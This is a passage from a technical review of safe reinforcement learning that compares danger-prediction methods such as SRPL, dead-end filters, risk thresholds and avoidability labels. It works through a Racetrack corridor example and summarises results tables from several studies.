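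Using a simulator this way is legitimate if one is available during training, and the finished policy no longer needs it. *Drive-JEPA* also takes its collision labels from a simulation, which replays recorded traffic. By contrast, Yan and colleagues gave their drone a side task of predicting the reward, the network's next internal state and whether the episode is over, all of which the agent can observe for itself. So when an agent with the danger task drives more safely in Closheim's comparison, the cause could be the choice of labels or just the additional information from the simulator.

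An experiment can separate these explanations by giving every agent labels from the simulator and varying only what the labels describe. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, did this in small grid worlds with a single reward at the end. The simulator fills in a short text giving the agent's position, its goal and next subgoal, its last action, whether that action made progress, and what the agent is carrying. The agent predicts this text, but its policy never receives the correct text as input.

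Nasir and colleagues compared this agent with a plain one on 60 tasks. Both solved the easiest tasks and failed on the hardest. The side task helped most on intermediate tasks, where the agent had to make an object before it could reach or hold it. They then removed parts of the text. On one intermediate task, the plain agent failed, an agent that predicted only its goal and subgoal earned a mean return of about 0.1, and an agent that predicted only its position, action and progress did well. Both of these predicting agents had labels from the simulator, so additional information alone cannot explain the difference between them.

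In Closheim's experiments, no agent learned to predict the danger zone without the unavoidable crash zone, or the reverse, and none had simulator labels about something other than danger. Closheim notes that it is therefore impossible to tell which of the two predictions was responsible for any improvement, and recommends training them as separate tasks.

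## The case for telling the policy how far away failure is

In the fourth approach, the policy receives a danger prediction as input alongside the ordinary observation, whereas Closheim's policy receives no such prediction. The prediction is a separate network's estimate of how many steps remain before a failure, and the policy has to learn how to use it. The method does not forbid any actions or change the reward.

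*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, called Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL), for agents that early failures have made too cautious.

### How early failures can make an agent too cautious

An untrained agent fails often. Mani and colleagues argue that if every failure brings a heavy penalty, the agent comes to overestimate the risk of nearly every state. It then stops exploring, so it never collects the experience that would correct the estimate.

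They link this to the primacy bias, which *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In one of that paper's experiments, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience and then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. Almost a million further steps of ordinary training did not repair the damage.

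Nikishin and colleagues also gave the data from a failing agent to a fresh network, which learned quickly from it. The parallel is loose, because their agent had adequate data but could not learn from it, whereas an overcautious agent stops collecting useful data. Their remedy was to reset the last layers of the network periodically while keeping the stored experience. When Mani and colleagues tried resets on a deep Q-learning agent, it failed far more often during training and performed hardly any better.

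They also trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen without dropping it, using constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm designed to keep the average number of failures below a limit. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but became worse at turning it. At a limit of one drop per hundred episodes, it learned not to move at all. Keeping still may be the easiest way to satisfy such a strict limit, so this caution does not necessarily reflect an overestimate of risk.

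### Island Navigation

Island Navigation, a small grid world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), provides a clearer case. A robot must cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. The original version has a single layout and supplies the distance to the nearest water cell, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. The two agents tested in 2017 had no mechanism for using that distance as a constraint. Both learned to reach the goal but stepped into the water more than 100 times in the process.

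An agent can memorise a route through a single layout, so Mani and colleagues made four layouts with different starts, goals and water cells, and picked one at random for each episode. The agent sees an image of the whole grid and must move in one of four directions at each step. It earns a reward only at the goal. Entering water brings a penalty and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps.

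One experiment on the island compared deep Q-learning agents trained with and without the true distance to water as an extra input. The informed agent learned low values for cells next to the water and high values for cells three steps away. It kept exploring and found the best policy. The uninformed agent gave low values to every cell. It avoided the water by moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start, and did not reach the goal consistently.

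The demonstration uses perfect information, so it shows the best case for a learned estimate. Distance also suits this world unusually well. The robot has no momentum and can always step back to the cell it came from, so no state makes a violation unavoidable, and the distance is the number of bad moves needed to reach the water. In the corridor, by contrast, a parked car and a car at speed 4 can both have 5 free cells ahead, but only the moving car can no longer avoid a violation.

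### The steps-to-cost model

Most environments do not supply such a distance, so SRPL learns a substitute from the agent's own runs. Its steps-to-cost model takes its name from the cost, a signal that marks violations separately from the reward. The model learns as follows:

1. At the end of an episode, the program labels each visited state with the number of actions the agent took from there until a violation.
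2. If no violation followed, the label is H, the length of a fixed safety horizon.
3. The program groups the labels into bins of a few steps each.
4. A neural network learns to predict, for each state, the probability of every bin.
5. The policy receives the state together with all of these probabilities.

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) later tested SRPL on recorded traffic and also used the label H when a violation was more than H steps away. The last bin therefore mixes runs that stayed safe with runs that failed late.

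The training loss for one labelled state is

loss = −log(probability the network gave to the correct bin)

A network that gives the correct bin a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each label occurred. Mani and colleagues note that in a small world such as Island Navigation, the model amounts to a count of past labels for each state.

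They used bins of 4 steps, with a horizon of 80 steps in two of their four main tasks and 40 in the other two. A horizon of 40 gives ten probabilities, which would extend the Racetrack agent's input from 15 numbers to 25. In tests on a driving task, smaller bins worked better, and lengthening the horizon helped up to about 50 steps.

Training data from the current policy alone covers too few states, while data from all of training reflects policies the agent stopped using long ago. As a compromise, Mani and colleagues keep a fixed-size buffer of runs and discard the oldest first. They also had to keep the policy's input from shifting too quickly, so with algorithms that update the policy at every step, they update the steps-to-cost model much less often.

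### One state in eight episodes

Take the car at speed 4 with 6 free cells ahead and a reliable motor. Let the horizon be 10 steps and each bin cover 2. Suppose that the buffer contains eight visits to this state:

| What the driver did | Visits | Label | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept the speed | 2 | 2 | 1–2 |
| braked once, then kept the speed | 3 | 3 | 3–4 |
| braked three times, then kept the speed | 1 | 4 | 3–4 |
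| braked to a stop and stayed parked | 2 | 10 | 9–10 |

The model should learn to assign 25% to the first bin, 50% to the second and 25% to the last. A safety critic trained on the same runs without a discount would give only a single risk of 75%. The distribution also shows when the crashes happened. Mani and colleagues argue that a single number gives too little information about the dangers ahead.

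### An input instead of a side task

An auxiliary task helps by enriching the shared features, as *Loss is its own Reward* (2016) describes, and the agent no longer needs the task's output after training. *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to safety by using a measure of feasibility to shape the features the network extracts from the state. In SRPL, the danger model is a separate network, so it can help only through the output that the policy receives as input.

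Those numbers add no information about the current state, because the model calculates them from the state that the policy already receives. With them, the policy doesn't have to learn the same calculation from rewards and penalties. However, the model has to keep running after training, and its mistakes are passed directly to the policy. Keswani and Bhattacharyya measured an average of 52 milliseconds per prediction, which they consider a small delay. A car at 15 metres per second travels about 80 centimetres in that time.

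Unlike Closheim's labels, those in SRPL require no simulator, only a signal that marks violations.

### Results on four tasks

Mani and colleagues added SRPL to four algorithms that pursue reward while limiting safety violations, and tested them on four tasks. In one, a robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position. In another, a simulated car had to drive through traffic. The other two came from Safety Gym, a set of navigation problems. In PointGoal1, a simple robot travels to a goal among hazards. In PointButton1, it must press the right buttons while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles.

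The first table gives performance at the end of training, without SRPL and then with it, averaged over five runs.

| Algorithm | Pen: return | Driving: success rate | PointGoal1: return | PointButton1: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 → 7,176 | 9% → 47% | 6.25 → 11.63 | 0.91 → 2.21 |
| TRPO-PID | 4,809 → 5,963 | 8% → 12% | 2.96 → 7.31 | 0.15 → 1.38 |
| SauteRL | 3,831 → 4,094 | 8% → 15% | 3.63 → 4.46 | −1.45 → −1.01 |
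| CRPO | 7,893 → 8,800 | 22% → 53% | 7.49 → 10.49 | 1.47 → 3.12 |

The second covers safety during training, where lower figures are better.

| Algorithm | Pen: failures | Driving: total cost | PointGoal1: cost per 100 steps | PointButton1: cost per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | 2,715 → 1,997 | 1.61 → 1.49 | 1.64 → 1.53 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 → 5,311 | 2,471 → 2,001 | 1.09 → 1.07 | 1.13 → 1.08 |
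| SauteRL | 9,100 → 6,316 | 10,170 → 8,682 | 1.08 → 1.05 | 1.09 → 1.04 |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 2,966 → 2,889 | 1.58 → 1.51 | 1.58 → 1.53 |

Every average improved, but some differences are uncertain or small. The 47% success rate for CPO with SRPL has a spread of ±34 percentage points. In the Safety Gym tasks, the cost fell by only 2% to 7%, so the agents mainly earned more reward at nearly the same rate of violations.

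SRPL also improved the conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, so a designer can combine a filter on actions with an estimate given to the policy as input. SRPL increased reward more when the robot worked from camera images. In PointGoal1 with images, it raised CPO's return from 2.54 to 8.13.

All four tasks reward progress along the way, so the only evidence for the method under sparse reward comes from Island Navigation, where the agent received the true distance. SRPL also does not remove the problem of extreme caution. With a cost limit of zero, the pen-turning agents learned nothing about the task, and Mani and colleagues set the limit to 0.1 for all of them.

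Keswani and Bhattacharyya obtained more mixed results with five algorithms on two datasets of recorded traffic, Waymo's and NuPlan. They trained each agent on 5,000 scenes and tested it on 1,000 others from the same dataset. Colliding or leaving the road adds to the agent's cost.

| Algorithm | Waymo: success | Waymo: cost | NuPlan: success | NuPlan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88% → 82% | 2.00 → 1.52 | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
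| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 90% | 2.03 → 1.54 | 72% → 66% | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 67% → 92% | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71% | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60 | 92% → 74% | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25 | 78% → 85% | 3.24 → 2.75 |

Success and cost both improved in four of the ten comparisons, and both worsened in one. CPO had gained a lot from SRPL in the original experiments, but here it reached its destination less often with SRPL on both collections. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suspect that its strict constraints and the danger estimates together make it too cautious in complex traffic. Their significance tests compare the 1,000 test scenes, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

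SRPL made CPO less sensitive to sensor errors. Adding random noise to the distance readings raised CPO's cost from about 2 to over 10, while the cost of CPO with SRPL stayed below 3.

### From pressing buttons to reaching a goal

Mani and colleagues also tested whether a danger model learned in one task helps in another. They trained the model on PointButton1, froze it and gave its output to a new CPO agent on PointGoal1. Because the original tasks have different input sizes, the researchers merged the sensor readings into one format that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

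With the frozen model, the agent learned faster than plain CPO and met the cost limit sooner, but an agent that trained a new danger model on PointGoal1 eventually performed better. An agent that fine-tuned the old model matched that performance and still met the limit sooner than the one that trained a new model. The frozen model also helped when Mani and colleagues transferred the policy along with it and when they changed the cost limit.

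A model trained on the runs of button-pressing agents was useful to an agent with a different goal, though the two tasks used the same robot and had similar hazards. Mani and colleagues attribute the frozen model's weaker final result to differences in where violations occur. The model may also have learned how often the button-pressing policies made mistakes.

### Doomed or badly handled

The labels record what happened after a state, but they don't show whether the agent could have prevented it. Suppose the buffer early in training contains five visits to each of two states in the corridor. The car has speed 4 in both states, but it has 5 free cells ahead in one and 6 in the other.

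| Free cells ahead | Labels from five visits | Could the car have stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | no |
| 6 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | yes |

With 5 free cells, the driver crashes on the third move despite full braking, and with 6, the driver also crashes on the third move, but because of braking only once. Both states get the same label, and more runs by the same drivers would not distinguish them. Only a run in which someone brakes four times in a row would show that the crash with 6 free cells was avoidable.

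Even then, the model treats that run as one observation among many. If one driver in a hundred stops in time, the correct probability of a crash is 99%, but a neural network that generalises between similar states can easily predict 100%.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the two cases separately. They call a viable state "feasible", but they call a policy feasible in a state only if that policy itself stays safe. One of their measures is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the given policy first violates the condition, so it equals zero only where that policy never fails. To find what other policies could achieve, their algorithm repeatedly changes the policy to reduce this measure wherever it is above zero. The region where the policy is safe then grows towards the full set of viable states.

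A learner can also search for the best outcome in recorded data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, use the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues with the signs reversed, so a positive value V(s) means that a violation is unavoidable. They fit V(s) to the values Q(s, a) of the recorded actions with an uneven loss:

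loss = w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

The weight w is 1 − τ for actions more dangerous than the current estimate V(s), and τ for the rest. With τ = 0.9, safer actions count nine times as much. Suppose half of the recorded actions in a state have the value −1, which means safe, and the others have the value +1. An ordinary average would be 0, but the uneven loss gives −0.8, which correctly indicates that the violation is avoidable. If only one action in ten is safe, the estimate rises to 0, and with fewer safe actions the violation appears unavoidable. A higher τ can make the estimate reflect rarer safe actions, but not ones that are absent from the data.

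The steps-to-cost model does not favor the best outcome in this way, but it can miss distant failures. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the track cannot avoid failure, but the model rates its position as safe because the failure is too far ahead. They consider such cases untypical of robots. In Racetrack, a car would need a speed above 40 for failure to be unavoidable but beyond a 40-step horizon, so badly handled states are a bigger problem there.

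### Whether many policies describe the state

Mani and colleagues nevertheless describe their representation as a property of states. They argue that a car in the wrong lane of a two-lane road is in danger no matter who is driving, and that a model trained on many policies should learn to recognize such dangers without learning the habits of any one driver.

To test this, they gave CPO three kinds of safety estimate. A single probability of failure under the current policy did not help, which they attribute to CPO already estimating the expected cost. A distribution over steps to failure helped when it was learned only from the current policy's runs, and worked best when it was learned from many past policies. They think learning from many policies worked best because it covers more states and the estimate changes less with each policy update.

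Both explanations are plausible, but neither requires the estimate to be independent of the policy. If πₖ is one of the policies in the buffer, the model learns the mixture

P(t | s) = Σₖ wₖ(s) Pₖ(t | s)

where Pₖ(t | s) is the probability that πₖ fails after t steps from state s, and wₖ(s) is its share of the recorded visits to that state. Like a safety critic's estimate, this mixture changes with the drivers. If nine in ten visits to the corridor state with 6 free cells come from drivers who always crash, and the rest from one who always stops, the model learns a 90% chance of a crash. Once only the better driver's runs remain in the buffer, it learns 0%.

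The buffer discards old runs so that the estimate stays relevant to the current policy. This is sensible for an agent that has to act on the estimate, but it conflicts with the claim that the estimate describes the state alone. Because the buffer mixes runs from different policies, the estimate comes closest to a property of the state when all the policies would have the same outcome, as they might in the wrong lane, and is least informative about states where the outcome depends on skill.

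The estimate can do less harm as an input to the policy than as a constraint on its actions. The policy also sees the original state, so it can learn to brake in a state that has led to a crash 90% of the time, whereas a filter might have kept the car away from that state altogether.

For some purposes, a designer wants the labels to depend on the policy. *ReAP* (2026), a system that monitors robots for signs of failure, also derives its labels from how each run ended. Every step of a successful run gets the target 0, while the target in a failed run rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The system has to predict whether the robot will fail under its present policy, because knowing that a better policy could have saved the run doesn't help an operator decide whether to stop it.

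## Which states to mark: certain failure or possible failure

The methods described so far disagree about whether an agent should treat only certain failure as dangerous or possible failure as well.

Marking only the states where failure is certain gives a late warning. Once the car is in a marked state, it can no longer avoid failure, so the mark is useful only one step earlier, when the agent can still reject the action that leads there. A state also stays unmarked if perfect driving could still avoid failure, so a driver who often forgets to brake gets no warning there.

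Marking states where failure is possible gives an earlier warning, but if the motor is unreliable, it marks every state in which the car is moving in the corridor. An agent that had to avoid all of these states could never set off. To be usable, the rule should mark only states where the probability of failure is above a set threshold.

### How the marked set grows as the threshold falls

Consider the corridor states with 0 to 19 free cells and a speed of 0 to 4, which makes 100 states. The motor fails on 10% of moves. Let R(v, d) be the lowest achievable risk of a crash for a car at speed v with d free cells ahead. The best driver always brakes, so

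R(v, d) = 0.9 × R(v − 1, d − v + 1) + 0.1 × R(v, d − v)

The first term covers moves in which the brakes work, and the second covers moves in which the motor fails. A parked car has a risk of 0, and a move that needs more cells than remain has a risk of 1. The table shows how many states a rule marks at each threshold.

| Marked if the lowest achievable risk is | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 | Total out of 100 |
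|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| at least 10% | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| at least 1% | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 30 |
| at least 0.1% | 3 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 40 |
| above zero | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Only 10 states are doomed. Each tenfold cut in the threshold adds another 10, because each further motor failure in a row is ten times less likely and a car at speed v needs v more free cells to survive it. From about speed 7 the set grows faster, because a car that brakes for longer has more moves on which the motor can fail. The corridor gives no basis for choosing one of these thresholds as correct.

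In a deterministic world, the main advantage of marking only states where failure is certain is that an agent outside the marked set can always stay outside it. A risk threshold also gives up this advantage. Suppose the threshold is 10%. A car at speed 4 with 10 free cells has a risk of 5.4%, so its state is unmarked. If its motor fails once, it has 6 free cells and a risk of 34%, so it enters the marked set even though the agent made no mistake.

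The threshold also does not limit the risk over a whole race. The 5.4% applies to a driver who is only trying to stop. A driver who passes ten such places, each with the same independent risk, has a 42% chance of crashing at one of them.

### Thresholds for dead ends

Fatemi and colleagues define a dead end as a state where a bad ending is certain. Applying this definition requires a threshold, because a learned value is rarely exactly −1, which would mean a bad ending is certain. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi use two learned values for each action, one for bad endings and one for recovery. They call a state a dead end if, for both values, the median over all actions is below a chosen threshold.

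The median is less sensitive than the maximum to one overestimated action, but it can mark a state as a dead end when the car could still avoid a crash. At speed 4, with 6 free cells and a reliable motor, only one of the nine accelerations lets the car stop in time. The median action leads to a certain crash, so this rule would call the state a dead end.

Their risk-sensitive version replaces the expected outcome with the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes. They illustrate it with the worst 10%. If a crash counts as −1 and everything else as 0, a state with crash risk r then gets the value

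−min(1, r / 0.1)

A car with a 5.4% risk gets −0.54, and every car with a risk of 10% or more gets −1, the same value as a doomed car. Killian and colleagues report that their method identifies dead ends earlier. At least in this simple case, the warning comes earlier because the risk threshold is lower.

### Dead-end avoidance against Recovery RL

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct experimental comparison. Their method, dead-end avoidance with recovery, builds on Recovery RL, but its critic scores an action by what the recovery policy would do next, whereas the critic in their version of Recovery RL uses what the task policy would do.

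They prove that, in the ideal form of their method, the filter permits everything that Recovery RL permits at the same threshold, and possibly more, because the best recovery policy has a risk no higher than any other policy's. They also show how to choose a threshold for this ideal form that keeps the agent out of dead ends. If a violation always comes within H steps of entering a dead end, an action that leads into one scores at least γᴴ, while the best safe action scores 0. With γ = 0.95 and H = 3, as in the corridor at speed 4, actions that lead into a dead end score at least 0.857. Any positive threshold up to that value separates them from the best safe action.

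The second proof does not account for randomness. In the noisy corridor, risks of 5%, 13% and 34% fall in the gap between 0 and 0.86, so which states count as dangerous again depends on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use a small threshold in practice to allow for randomness and for errors in the critic.

The researchers tested Recovery RL and dead-end avoidance on five navigation tasks in which any violation ends the episode. They first trained the critics and recovery policies on 2 million recorded steps, half from an ordinary learning agent and half from random actions. They then tuned each method's threshold to make the two similarly safe. The table gives the result for Recovery RL first.

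| Task | Reward | Violation rate in 500 test episodes | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 → 2.9 | 3.8% → 2.3% | 311 → 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 → 20.8 | 0% → 1.8% | 92 → 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 → 14.1 | 7.8% → 3.5% | 408 → 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 → 15.4 | 4.3% → 9.1% | 1,006 → 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 22.0% → 4.8% | 546 → 706 |

Dead-end avoidance earned much more reward on three tasks and about the same on the other two. In testing, it had fewer violations on three of the five tasks and more on the other two. On CarGoal1, it earned over eight times as much reward but violated the condition about twice as often, so some of its gain may come from taking more risk.

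Zhang and colleagues also attached each filter to the same task policy after it had finished training without one. On DoggoGoal1, the Recovery RL filter overrode 98.7% of the policy's actions and left it with a reward of 0.8, while the dead-end filter overrode 78% and left it with 13.3. There were almost no violations with either filter. On DynamicEnv, the dead-end filter raised the reward from 1.9 to 18.8, but violations also rose, from 0.4% to 3.2%.

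The methods in these comparisons differ in more than the target. The dead-end critic also learns by a method that avoids scoring actions absent from its data, and it stays fixed while the task policy trains. In one ablation, Zhang and colleagues kept the threshold the same and gave Recovery RL a critic that plans over several steps of recovery, but without this training method. Recovery RL became much less cautious, though it still intervened often and earned little reward. Judging states by the best recovery therefore seems to help, but only if the critic can estimate that recovery from limited data.

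### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also supports marking as few states as possible. It proves that an agent can learn its task without accounting for a safety filter and, in the long run, perform as well as the best safe policy, provided the filter is perfect. A perfect filter leaves an action unchanged if every possible outcome keeps the agent in the largest set of states where it can stay safe with certainty, and replaces any other action with one that meets this condition.

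The filter turns any behaviour the agent proposes into safe behaviour and leaves policies that are already safe unchanged. The filtered agent can therefore produce exactly the safe behaviours, and it earns the same rewards for them as if safety had been imposed directly. To the agent, the filter is part of the environment, so any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with fixed rules also converges here. A learned policy that comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment also comes within ε of the best safe return in the real one.

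The theorem has several conditions:

- Every episode must start inside the safe set.
- The rules of the environment and the filter must stay fixed.
- Rewards must be bounded.
- The same filter must run during training and afterwards.

In a deterministic world, the perfect filter excludes only violations and doomed states, so the theorem supports the rule against certain failure. When outcomes are random, the theorem supports a much stricter rule, because Oh and colleagues require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. In noisy Racetrack, the filter would let a parked car set off only if coasting would take it over the goal line before it hit a wall. On a map where the goal lies around a bend, the car would stay on the start line forever. The theorem still holds there, because the best policy with zero probability of failure also keeps the car on the start line.

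Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive fast around a circle. They trained two imperfect filters. One uses a learned value function to check whether the car is safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by emergency driving, and accepts the action only if the car stops. In five runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations during training. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with the two unfiltered methods used for comparison. With either filter, the car's final performance was at least as good as with the unfiltered methods.

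The experiment does not show that a designer should mark as few states as possible. The simulating filter is stricter than a perfect one, because it rejects an action whenever its own emergency driving fails, even if a better driver could stop. Yet on the circle task, the agent learned faster and ended with a higher return with this filter than with the value-based one. Oh and colleagues suggest that the simulating filter kept the agent from wasting time on unsafe attempts.

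The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes, so a filter that doesn't hurt performance in the long run can still hurt it when training is limited. On DoggoGoal1, the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with the dead-end filter scored 7.0, while a policy trained without a filter scored 13.3 after they attached the same filter. They attribute the low score to harder exploration, which slowed learning.

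### A comparison with no doomed states

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) compares a risk-sensitive method with two reachability-based methods, RCRL and RESPO. RCRL learns a safety value function and is designed to keep the agent inside the estimated safe set. RESPO estimates the probability of a future violation and balances reward against safety costs.

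The risk-sensitive method has a regular controller that pursues the task and an emergency controller that protects the agent. Under fixed policies, the probability of surviving n steps shrinks roughly in proportion to Λⁿ. If Λ is 0.99, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. The emergency controller maximises Λ, assuming that the regular controller makes the worst choice available. The regular controller then minimises the average task cost among runs that stay safe.

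In the first test, an agent had to cross a 5 × 5 grid with three hazardous cells in the middle column. The regular controller chose a direction, and the emergency controller chose between normal mode and shield mode. In normal mode, the agent moved as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise slipped or stayed put. In shield mode, that probability fell to 0.6, but the shield blocked every move into a hazard. The second test used a simplified car task with 169 safe states and a similar shield.

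Lin and colleagues trained each method 100 times on each task, then calculated the probability of a violation within 60 decisions. This probability was zero for the risk-sensitive method and high for RCRL and RESPO, which also reached the goal less often.

This is good evidence for the risk-sensitive method on these two tasks, but it doesn't help much in deciding which states to mark. An agent that always uses the shield never enters a hazard, so no safe state makes failure certain or even carries an unavoidable risk of it. A correct label for certain failure would therefore mark no safe states. Without the shield, any move in the grid could slip, so the agent could eventually enter a hazard from any cell, and a label for possible failure would mark every cell.

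The two losing methods also use different targets from each other, since RESPO already predicts the probability of a violation. Both trade reward against safety through an adjustable penalty, which may explain their violations better than the choice of which states to mark. Both also optimise discounted objectives, while the risk-sensitive method optimises a long-run average.

### Avoidability when scoring agents

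The distinction also matters after training, because a crash is evidence of bad driving only if the driver could have avoided it. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six driving models by inserting pedestrians and parked cars into real camera images. They placed each object where the recorded car would hit it 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. They counted a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path could not prevent it.

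With half a second's notice, 22% of the samples from one driving dataset and 28% from the other were unavoidable, but none were with longer notice. Stopping distance roughly accounts for the difference. A car travelling at v metres per second covers vt metres in t seconds and needs about v²/16 metres to stop, so it can stop in time only if v is at most 16t. This limit is about 29 km/h for half a second and 58 km/h for a full second, and no car in the benchmark drove faster than 40 km/h.

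Leaving out the unavoidable samples changed the measured safety improvement by at most 0.2 percentage points, because the models also failed on nearly all the avoidable ones. With a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, the best result for any model still had 62% unsafe plans, even though braking could have prevented all of these collisions.

The correction would matter more for a model that drives well. A model that avoided every avoidable collision at half a second's notice would still crash in 22% or 28% of all samples, and it would look unsafe without the label.

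The label is also approximate. It accounts for braking but not swerving, so some collisions labelled unavoidable may have been avoidable, as happened when Vamsi and colleagues tested only one emergency manoeuvre. It can also err in the opposite direction, because it assumes that the car brakes immediately.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a different rule. In their system, language models write traffic scenarios that make a simulated car crash. They call a crash avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of room to the side or more clear road ahead than

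v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

By this rule, 60% of the crashes were avoidable on average, with 40% in one test setup and 80% in another that used a different speed policy. Ghazal and colleagues chose the rule's numbers themselves, and they describe the result as weak evidence that a crash reveals a correctable fault.

The choice of numbers can change a state's label. At 15 metres per second, the formula requires 18.8 metres of clear road, but a car braking at 8 m/s² needs only 14.1. If the car has 16 metres ahead and no room to the side, the formula implies that it can't stop in time, even though braking at 8 m/s² would stop it. The two-second window also matters, because the mistake that made a crash unavoidable may have happened before the window began.

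Even a correct label of certain failure doesn't indicate how bad the failure will be. Theodoridis and colleagues trained one of their models to brake and kept the unavoidable cases so that it would learn to slow down as much as possible. A car that can't avoid a pedestrian should still brake, but a prediction that scores every action as a certain crash doesn't favor braking over any other action.

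### The last chance to avoid failure

Testers can use the boundary between the two kinds of state to find useful test cases. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) starts tests at or near "boundary states", which are not doomed themselves but have at least one action that might lead to a doomed state. An agent that started in a doomed state would fail whatever it did, so testers could not use its failure to judge what it had learned.

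To find these states, a program searches for any route that completes the task. Whenever it reaches a violation, it backs up and tries another branch. If it abandons one branch from a state and later succeeds through another, it records that state as a boundary state.

The program repeats each action to discover outcomes that depend on chance. If the rarest outcome has probability p, it needs

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

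repetitions to see that outcome with confidence c. For a 10% motor failure and 90% confidence, this comes to 22. The confidence applies to each action separately. With 22 tries for each of Racetrack's nine accelerations, the chance of seeing the motor fail at least once for all nine is only about 39%.

Tappler and colleagues tested agents trained on *Super Mario Bros.* for 80,000 episodes. Starting from the boundary states, the safest agent failed in 10% of tests and the least safe in about 38%. Tests that started a few steps before or after a boundary state revealed further failures, so it is not enough to test an agent's recovery only from the exact last point where it can still avoid failure.

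Boundary states could also provide a warning that needs no probability threshold. At speed 4 with a reliable motor, a car with 0 to 5 free cells is doomed. A car with 6 to 14 is in a boundary state, because accelerating would doom it. With 15 or more, no single action can doom it. An agent could learn these as three separate classes, which would distinguish a car that must avoid certain actions from one that is already doomed. The boundary class is still broad, because a car with 6 free cells must brake now, while one with 14 only has to avoid accelerating.

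### An experiment to separate the two targets

None of these studies varies only which states the agent learns to mark. Noisy Racetrack would allow such a test. The test needs noise because, with a reliable motor, the lowest achievable risk is 0 in every viable state and 1 in every doomed one, so predicting that risk would be the same as predicting certain failure.

Closheim never trained the prediction of certain crashes separately from the prediction of crash risk. An experiment could do this on one map. A program would first calculate the lowest achievable crash risk after every action in every state. One agent would learn to predict whether each action makes a crash certain (1) or not (0), and another would learn to predict the risk itself. Both agents' labels would come from the calculated risks. The agents would use the same network with nine extra outputs, the same side-task weight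 and the same training episodes.

A third agent could predict something unrelated to danger, such as the distance to the goal after each action, to control for the extra information from the simulator. Each agent would need many training runs, since Gros's otherwise identical runs differed a lot in how soon they first reached the goal.

The most informative tests would start from states where the labels differ. In the corridor at speed 4, these include states with 6 to 10 free cells, where the first agent's label for braking is always 0 while the second agent's falls from 34% to 5%. If learning about possible failure helps, the second agent should leave itself more room before it reaches such states and crash less often. If it also wins fewer races or takes longer to finish them, its labels have made it too cautious. Repeating the experiment with the same two tables as filters would show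 whether the better target depends on how the agent uses the prediction.

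## What danger predictions do to behaviour when reward is sparse

A danger prediction can help an agent avoid crashes, but to win at Racetrack the agent must also find a goal it may never have reached. If it has learned only that driving ends in a penalty, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stand still. In Closheim's experiment, some agents drove carefully and won more races, while others stood still.

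### Five agents and a reference

Closheim's five agents all use the actor-critic algorithm A2C and differ only in their side tasks:

- Plain A2C has none.
- The replay agent uses value replay.
- The danger-only agent predicts the combined label for the unavoidable crash zone (UCZ) and the danger zone (DZ).
- The combined agent uses both the danger task and value replay.
- The adapted UNREAL agent uses value replay, reward prediction and input prediction.

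For comparison, Closheim trained a deep Q-learning agent (DQN) with the same hidden layers. DQN had already done well in Racetrack, so Closheim treated its results as an upper bound.

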